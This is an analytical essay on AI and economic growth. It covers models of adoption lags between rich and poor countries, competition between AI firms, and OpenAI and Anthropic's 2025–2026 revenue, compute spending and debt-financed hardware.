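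In the comments, Davidson describes the version he considers perhaps the most plausible, though he would still bet against it. The company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of physical capital, which doubles every month at first and then faster. Monthly doubling alone would bring it to only $16 trillion, about 4% of the rest of the world's $400 trillion. To match the rest of the world in six months, each doubling would have to take about 13% less time than the one before.

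## The adoption-lag model: shared growth with an income gap

Davidson asks whether a leading country could keep the gains from AI to itself. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) instead assumes that every economy eventually gets the same boost to growth, but that poorer ones get it about ten years late. The model comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. No country runs away in the model, but the delay still leaves average income in the developing world at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been.

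### A five-year lag at different growth rates

Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one five years behind. The follower's output today equals the leader's output five years ago, so the gap between them equals the leader's growth over those five years. If both grow 2% a year, the leader produces about 10% more than the follower (1.02^5 = 1.10). If both grow 30% a year, it produces about 3.7 times as much (1.30^5 = 3.71).

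The table follows a leader whose growth speeds up and later slows down:

| Years | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2% | 2% | 1.10 |
| 6–10 | 10% | 2% | 1.61 |
| 11–15 | 30% | 10% | 3.71 |
| 16–20 | 30% | 30% | 3.71 |
| 21–25 | 10% | 30% | 1.61 |
| 26–30 | 2% | 10% | 1.10 |

With a constant five-year lag, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's rises while growth accelerates, stays the same while the growth rate is constant, and falls when the leader's growth slows first. In Davidson's equation, the growth rate is proportional to size, so growth always accelerates and the ratio keeps rising.

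### From machines to growth

Latham-Proença's economy consists of many tasks. Machines do a fraction f of them and people do the rest:

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1−f))^(1−f)

K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A their productivity. If machines do 40% of the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by about 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32), because people still have to do the other 60%. When machines do all the tasks (f = 1), the economy grows like the simplest reinvestment loop, at s × q − depreciation. Here the reinvestment share s covers machines of all kinds, and q is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of them.

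In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year. Latham-Proença took the 18% from a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which q is 0.5, depreciation is 10% and households choose to invest 56% of output (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18). With the same q and depreciation, investing 25% would give growth of only 2.5%. Latham-Proença pointed out that a 25% share could also produce 18% growth if depreciation were 5% and q were 0.92, but did not estimate the three numbers separately.

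The model interpolates growth for the years before full automation. Each additional tenth of today's human tasks that AI takes over multiplies the sum of the growth rate and 5% depreciation by about 1.13. Growth reaches 7.7% when AI has taken over half of those tasks and 12.1% at three quarters. Automation follows an S-shaped curve over 15 years. Latham-Proença allows a few years for research and software, and roughly another decade for factories, power supply, regulation and reorganizing firms.

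Reinvestment therefore justifies the 18%, but the simulation does not model it. The calculator does not track whether a country has bought enough machines or how it paid for them.

### Why poorer countries automate later

A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. In an example from Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an employer can replace one worker with a robot for $50,000 a year, including upkeep. In Seattle, the worker earns $65,000, so the robot saves the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker earns $2,000, so the robot would cost the employer $48,000 more than the worker.

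As machines get cheaper, the robot eventually pays in Lilongwe too. The lag D is

D = h × log2(cost disadvantage)

where h is the time in which machine costs halve. The cost disadvantage says how much worse the ratio of machine costs to labor costs is in the poorer country. With costs halving every three years, the raw wages in the example give a lag of 15 years. If the worker in Lilongwe also produces a third as much as the one in Seattle, the disadvantage shrinks from 32.5 to about 11, and the lag to about ten years. Expensive credit, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers would lengthen it again.

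Latham-Proença's central value for the adoption lag is ten years. The main evidence comes from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and cellphones about eight years after. But after adopting new technologies, non-Western countries used them on average only 47% as intensively as Western ones, so Latham-Proença added a few years to the lag.

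### The size of the gap

The model compares two versions of the same developing world, with 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China and an average income of $4,200. In one version the AI boost arrives at once, and in the other it arrives ten years late. Both also have ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. The equations give these results:

| Year | Boost to growth without the lag | Boost with the lag | Income without the lag as a multiple of income with it |
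|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10.2 points | 0 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 16 points | 2.4 points | 2.7 |
| 20 | 16 points | 10.2 points | 4.4 |
| 25 | 16 points | 16 points | 4.95 |

The last figure is e^(0.16 × 10), because the boost is 16 percentage points and arrives ten years late. Average income in year 25 is about $108,000 without the lag and $22,000 with it. The delayed countries are still five times richer than when they started, so the outcome counts as shared growth.

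Coefficient Giving estimates that cutting the adoption lag from ten years to nine would be worth $42.6 trillion, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year. The estimate covers 25 years, 15 for the takeoff and ten for the lag, and discounts future income at 4% a year, so a dollar in year 25 counts as about 37 cents. (The post calls the window 15 years in one place, but its totals use 25.) Removing the whole lag would be worth about $1.25 quadrillion, an average of $125 trillion per year of lag, so the first year saved is the least valuable.

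A separate calculation of human welfare uses no discounting and treats a 1% rise in income as equally valuable to rich and poor. By that measure, one year of faster adoption is worth as much as saving 115 million lives.

These totals depend heavily on the central scenario's assumptions. With a five-year lag, the final ratio would be 2.2 instead of 4.95. If AI took over only half of the remaining tasks, the ratio would be 1.8. If full automation brought 30% growth, the ratio would be about 16.

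On its own, the length of the takeoff affects only when the ratio stops widening. But falling machine costs drive both the takeoff and the lag. If costs halved every year and a half instead of every three years, both would take half as long. Poorer countries would then be fewer years behind, though the final ratio would still be 2.2. The parts of the lag that come from building power plants or training managers might not shrink, however.

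After year 25, nothing in the model would close the gap. The gap would persist if growth stayed at 18%, keep widening if growth kept accelerating, and close if the AI boost faded, since the leaders would slow down first. Latham-Proença also considers a future in which poorer countries grow faster than the leaders while growth stays high. That would require growth to come from ideas that poorer countries can copy freely, but most of the gains in this model come from machines, which have to be bought.

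### Does the lag stay fixed?

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, objected that many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions. Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. The few countries that caught up mostly began by exporting goods made with cheap labor and reinvesting the earnings. AI may close that route by automating that work. Latham-Proença concedes that assuming a shared endpoint is probably too optimistic.

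Imam and Temple's *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (2026) supports Andersen. They sorted countries into four groups by productivity relative to the United States, meaning how much a country gets out of its machines and workers. Countries in the lowest group took 44 years on average to leave it. When countries were grouped by capital per worker instead, leaving the lowest group took 16 years. Among countries whose workforce had less education than the median, leaving the lowest productivity group took 79 years, compared with 28 for the rest. Imam and Temple don't claim that schooling caused the difference. Their waiting times also measure something broader than the adoption of one technology, so they can't directly replace the ten-year lag. But they make it hard to believe that every poor country has the same short lag.

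The income gap could also widen indefinitely if countries reinvest different shares of their output. Suppose that a fully automated leader invests 56% of its output, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario, while a poorer country with the same machines invests 40%. The leader grows 18% a year and the follower 10%, so the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's doubles about every nine years. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that both countries get the same final boost. Yet Coefficient Giving itself expects money to flow from poor countries to rich ones during the takeoff, which would make machines harder to afford where they are already scarce.

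Other work suggests that the boost could be smaller as well as later. According to the OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), poorer countries may gain less from AI because they have few knowledge-intensive services. In an article carried by the news agency IPS (2026), researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimate that at current levels of preparedness AI will add only 0.2% to sub-Saharan Africa's output over a decade. That estimate assumes far less than full automation, so it casts more doubt on the model's scenario than on its arithmetic.

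A more hopeful view of the lag comes from Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*. In their model, a country far behind has more to copy and so improves faster. In the long run it grows at the same rate as the frontier, with

relative income = (c ÷ (impatience + g))^(1/ε)

where g is the frontier's growth rate, c sums up the country's skills, property rights and costs of adoption, and ε measures how much easier copying becomes as the gap widens. Take an impatience of 4%, an ε of 1 and a country with a fifth of frontier income when the frontier grows 2% a year. It is then about 80 years behind. If the frontier grew 18% a year for good, the country would settle at about 5.5% of frontier income, but only 16 years behind.

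So faster growth at the frontier can shorten the lag in years and still widen the income gap. The gap also widens in Latham-Proença, but here the lag results from growth instead of being a fixed number. The model leaves out machines and trade, and it describes a frontier that grows steadily rather than one that accelerates.

Latham-Proença's model has no trade either. Booming frontier economies might buy more from poorer countries, but Coefficient Giving expects this to help mainly mineral and energy exporters and tourist destinations, because robots would make rich countries better at manufacturing. It also doubts that regulation in rich countries, or AI that teaches people to run complex factories, would outweigh the reasons for the lag. It acknowledges that if AI could automate only office work, poorer countries could specialize in physical work, and the post's main point would become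 "much less important".

### Companies that fall behind

A lag works the same way between companies. If two AI firms both triple their computing power every year and one is six months behind, the leader always has about 1.7 times as much. That ratio holds only if the follower keeps tripling, and it may not earn enough to do so. In Latham-Proença's model, a country's lag depends on its wages and machine costs, so the leader's success doesn't lengthen it, but a firm that loses sales to the leader has less to spend on chips and may fall further behind.

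AI customers can leave quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that use of a new model rises fast and levels off within weeks. Some new models mainly take users from competitors, while others mostly attract new users. Many of the apps in the data used several models at once, which gives a lagging developer some protection. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, so a developer that drops to second place with such a firm may lose nearly all of that firm's business.

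A firm can also be absorbed by another. The AI cloud company Prime Intellect bought Moondream largely for its methods of making AI models run faster, and Moondream's founders will lead Prime Intellect's work on inference (Bishop 2026, *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*). A small developer need not be failing to be bought, but selling is an option for one that can't pay for its next round of hardware.

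Countries mostly don't face these risks. Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, argued that a company that can't pay its workers, suppliers and lenders goes out of business, but a country can't go out of business. Countries also produce mostly for themselves. Exports were only about 10% of the American economy when Krugman wrote. Pepsi's success usually comes at Coca-Cola's expense, whereas a rival country's growth gave the United States a larger market and cheaper imports.

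A country can still lose its outside funding. In the 1980s, foreign investors stopped lending to Mexico, and it had to run large trade surpluses to pay the interest on its debts. That left less for investment at home, but Mexico kept its workers and its tax base, and the investors came back after 1990.

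## AI company accounts in 2025 and 2026: what pays for the hardware now

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, needs outside funding every quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. In the simplest reinvestment loop, the owners spend a share s of their output on hardware, and s can't exceed one, so no company in that loop could spend as much relative to its revenue as OpenAI does.

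OpenAI has little revenue left for computing after its other costs. In 2025 it spent about $16 billion on cloud computing, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs that year at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion. Its non-computing costs were therefore about $18 billion, more than its revenue. Part of that was stock pay, which uses no cash, but investors must still have paid for most of the computing.

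The loss rose by $0.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Revenue growth then seems to have paused. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

### Anthropic on the same basis

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, comes close to covering its costs. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies submit before selling shares to the public, and it added third-quarter results a week later. Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion and the operating loss was $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing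 rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

Some news reports give far larger losses. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that about $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash loss on the company's convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose in value along with the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing, but Anthropic's entire computing bill for the quarter was under $10 billion.

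The raw figures exaggerate the gap between the two companies' revenue. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue included partner sales at full price, and that the figure under OpenAI's usual method was $50 billion. If the same ratio holds for the third quarter, counting partner sales in full raises OpenAI's revenue from $10 billion to about $14 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion. OpenAI's loss stays at $10.9 billion, because the partners' share is also added to its costs, but falls to 78% of revenue.

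Adjusted results also leave out certain costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss omits $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to at least $13.5 billion. Anthropic had a 15% profit on its adjusted basis and a 3% loss on the ordinary basis. On either basis, OpenAI needed a lot of investors' money to get through the quarter, while Anthropic needed little or none.

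### The implied reinvestment share

Computing spending per dollar of revenue is the closest measure in the accounts to the models' reinvestment share. The 2023 spending figure comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. The half-year figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third-quarter ratio comes from Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

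| Company and period | Revenue | Spending on computing | Spending per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.01 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.8 billion | $0.58 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | about $16 billion | $1.22 |
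| OpenAI, 2026 (estimate) | about $35 billion | $50 billion | $1.43 |

The last row assumes that OpenAI will spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, as its president, Greg Brockman, testified, and that its fourth-quarter revenue will be at the $50 billion annual rate.

Other methods put OpenAI's computing spending between about $1.00 and $2.09 per dollar of revenue. If computing made up the same share of total costs in the third quarter as in 2025, OpenAI spent about $11 billion on it, or $1.11 per dollar of revenue. The maximum of $2.09 assumes that OpenAI had no other adjusted costs. Counting partner sales in full raises its 2026 revenue to about $49 billion and lowers the ratio to about $1.02. Also counting the computing that partners use to run OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI estimates adds roughly 25% to OpenAI's own, raises the ratio to about $1.28.

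These totals combine computing that serves customers with computing for research and training. A company can pay for serving customers out of the sales it supports, but it has to pay for research and training long before they earn anything. If serving customers took 40 cents (an invented figure) of each dollar of revenue at both companies, Anthropic would have spent about $3 billion on computing for research in the third quarter. OpenAI, which spent $1.11 on computing per dollar of revenue, would have spent about $7 billion. So OpenAI could well be investing more in its future models despite having less revenue.

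The innovation-network model and Cunningham and colleagues' condition assume that companies reinvest a constant share of revenue, so that 1% more revenue buys 1% more computing. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold and its spending on computing rose 3.8-fold, or only about 0.5% more spending for each 1% increase in revenue. If that held in general, the revenue loops in Cunningham and colleagues' sum would be half as strong.

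It probably reflects a shortage more than a choice. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring because its servers could not keep up with demand. Anthropic caught up in the third quarter, when its revenue grew 47% and its spending on computing grew about 77%, or roughly 1.5% for each 1% of revenue growth. OpenAI's figures for 2025 and 2026 give about 1.2%. Spending a constant share of revenue on computing fits neither company in any of these periods, though it may be a tolerable long-run average.

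### Who buys the chips

Both companies mostly rent their hardware. Rent spreads the price of a chip over several years, so their bills understate how much someone has to invest up front to supply them.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows one Anthropic investment plan in detail. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. Of that debt, $34.5 billion pays for TPUs, specialised chips that Google uses and sells.

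A company created for this one deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion, but not losses on the other $4.5 billion.

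If the debt is repaid in five equal yearly payments at 5.75% interest, each dollar of hardware costs about 24 cents a year, and the whole $34.5 billion costs Anthropic about $8 billion a year. Buying the same hardware outright would have taken nearly four years of its revenue at the November 2025 rate.

Growth needs even more money up front. A firm with revenue of $100 million that spends $50 million a year on leases, at 25 cents a year per dollar of hardware, has the use of $200 million worth. For the firm to double its hardware within a year, someone has to buy another $200 million worth, twice the firm's revenue, but the firm's annual lease bill rises by only $50 million. An AI company can therefore report a reinvestment share of 50% while the hardware it uses grows much faster than it could if the company spent that share on buying hardware.

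The remaining $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centers. Lenders provided the money before construction began, relying on future rent for repayment. Google agreed to cover part of the losses if the company renting the buildings for Anthropic stops paying.

Richer companies own most of the chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 in Nvidia H100 equivalents. About 16 million were in operation worldwide.

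| AI developer | Computing power (millions of H100s) | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 | cloud companies |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | cloud companies |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | xAI |
| Google DeepMind | a little under 2 | Google |
| Meta's AI lab | roughly 1 | Meta |

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, close to its average growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and uses up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, which earn much of their money from other businesses such as advertising and online shopping.

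Customers pay far less than that for AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. So the industry spends about $5 on infrastructure for each dollar that customers spend on generative AI. The true ratio is somewhat lower, because some of the chips are used to make money in other ways, such as selecting the posts and advertisements that Meta's users see.

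Borrowing covers part of the difference. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a November 2026 Reuters report on a Bank of England warning. If all that money went into AI, it would pay for about 30% of the year's capital spending. Most of the rest has to come from the cloud companies' profits.

Shareholders and holders of convertible notes fund the AI companies themselves. Investors put $110.8 billion into Anthropic in the first half of 2026, about 12 times its computing bill for those months. Because its operations also brought in cash, Anthropic could keep most of the money, and it held $131.7 billion at the end of June. That reserve now helps Anthropic persuade suppliers and lenders that it will pay its future bills.

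By November, Anthropic had signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter rate. If revenue stopped growing, computing would cost $1.55 per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic would depend on investors about as much as OpenAI does now.

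The Chinese journalist 龙 notes in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel one of these contracts, for up to $45 billion of computing, with 90 days' notice. Anthropic also expanded its plans as sales grew. In December 2025, it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029, and it signed most of its larger contracts after demand for its coding products rose sharply.

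### How the models compare

In Davidson's 2023 model, chip spending grows about 25% a year once investors recognize AI's potential. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Davidson's worry that AI companies might fail to raise money for training runs above about $5 billion also looks dated, at least for the leading companies.

Investors are funding AI hardware before AI has earned the money to pay for it. In this they resemble GATE's planner more than the owners in the simplest loop, but AI investment takes almost 1% of world output, compared with the planner's 24%. Judging by the Anthropic leases, one reason for the gap may be that lenders want their money back in five years, with racks as collateral and a large company's guarantee. A lender on those terms depends on a few years of sales and gains nothing from full automation in the 2040s,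 which accounts for much of the planner's payoff.

GATE's adjustment costs fit the record badly. The world's computing power tripled in 2025, so the new hardware amounted to about 200% of the existing stock. At that rate, GATE's formula gives an average cost of $39 for each $1 of hardware. GATE's starting price of $40,000 for an H100 may already include some markup for scarcity, but a 39-fold markup would mean an underlying price of only about $1,000. Hourly chip rents did rise in early 2026, but only by about 30%. If the formula used an exponent of 2, as GATE does for ordinary capital, instead of 4, the average cost would be $3. So money may be able to speed up the loop more than GATE implies, at least while the chip industry is still small relative to the economy.

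That condition may not last. Epoch AI considers what happens if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and keep growing fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. For them to continue growing fourfold after that, the world would have to more than double its spending each year, even allowing for better chips. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output.

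Cloud companies' advertising profits could not pay for that, and the bond market could not do so for long. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Until then, outside money can pay for the expansion. After that, AI's own output would have to pay for most of the chips, much as in the models' reinvestment loop.

### What investors' expectations do to a lead

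OpenAI has fallen behind Anthropic in revenue but can still raise money. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Selling 1% of the company at that valuation would bring in $12.5 billion, more than its adjusted loss for the quarter. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. With partner sales counted in full for both, the valuations would be about 22 times annual revenue for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic, so investors don't seem to think either has lost.

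OpenAI can therefore spend about two and a half times as much on computing per dollar of revenue as Anthropic does. In the two-firm example, a follower with a high enough reinvestment share catches up. OpenAI's plans are also larger. 龙 reports that in August OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on computing by 2030 and aimed for 30 gigawatts of capacity, while Anthropic had signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts by September.

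Other evidence favors Anthropic, the company with the higher sales. Its cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion, against OpenAI's planned $50 billion for the year. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI within a year.

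Better credit gives a leading company only a small advantage. The protected lenders in the TPU deal accepted 5.75% interest, while the unprotected ones wanted 8.5%. Over a five-year lease, a company borrowing at the lower rate gets about 8% more hardware for the same payments. Whether a company can borrow at all matters more. Broadcom, which gains when more TPUs go into use, helped Anthropic get most of this loan by agreeing to share the risk. A smaller developer without such a supplier might have to pay for its chips up front.

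A developer with more chips than its customers need can also rent them out. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has leased its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a rival, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic gets computing power sooner than any new factory could have supplied it, and xAI gets income that can help pay for its next data center. xAI was planning to more than double its own computing power at Colossus 2.

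All of this depends on lenders and shareholders staying optimistic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's payments for computing are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Investors' optimism can also fade quickly. In October 2026, shares in the cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell more than 30% as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with the revenue it generates. If new funding stopped, Anthropic's cash at the end of June would cover more than three years of computing at its third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. OpenAI would have to cut its spending by roughly half, or find the money elsewhere, within a few quarters.
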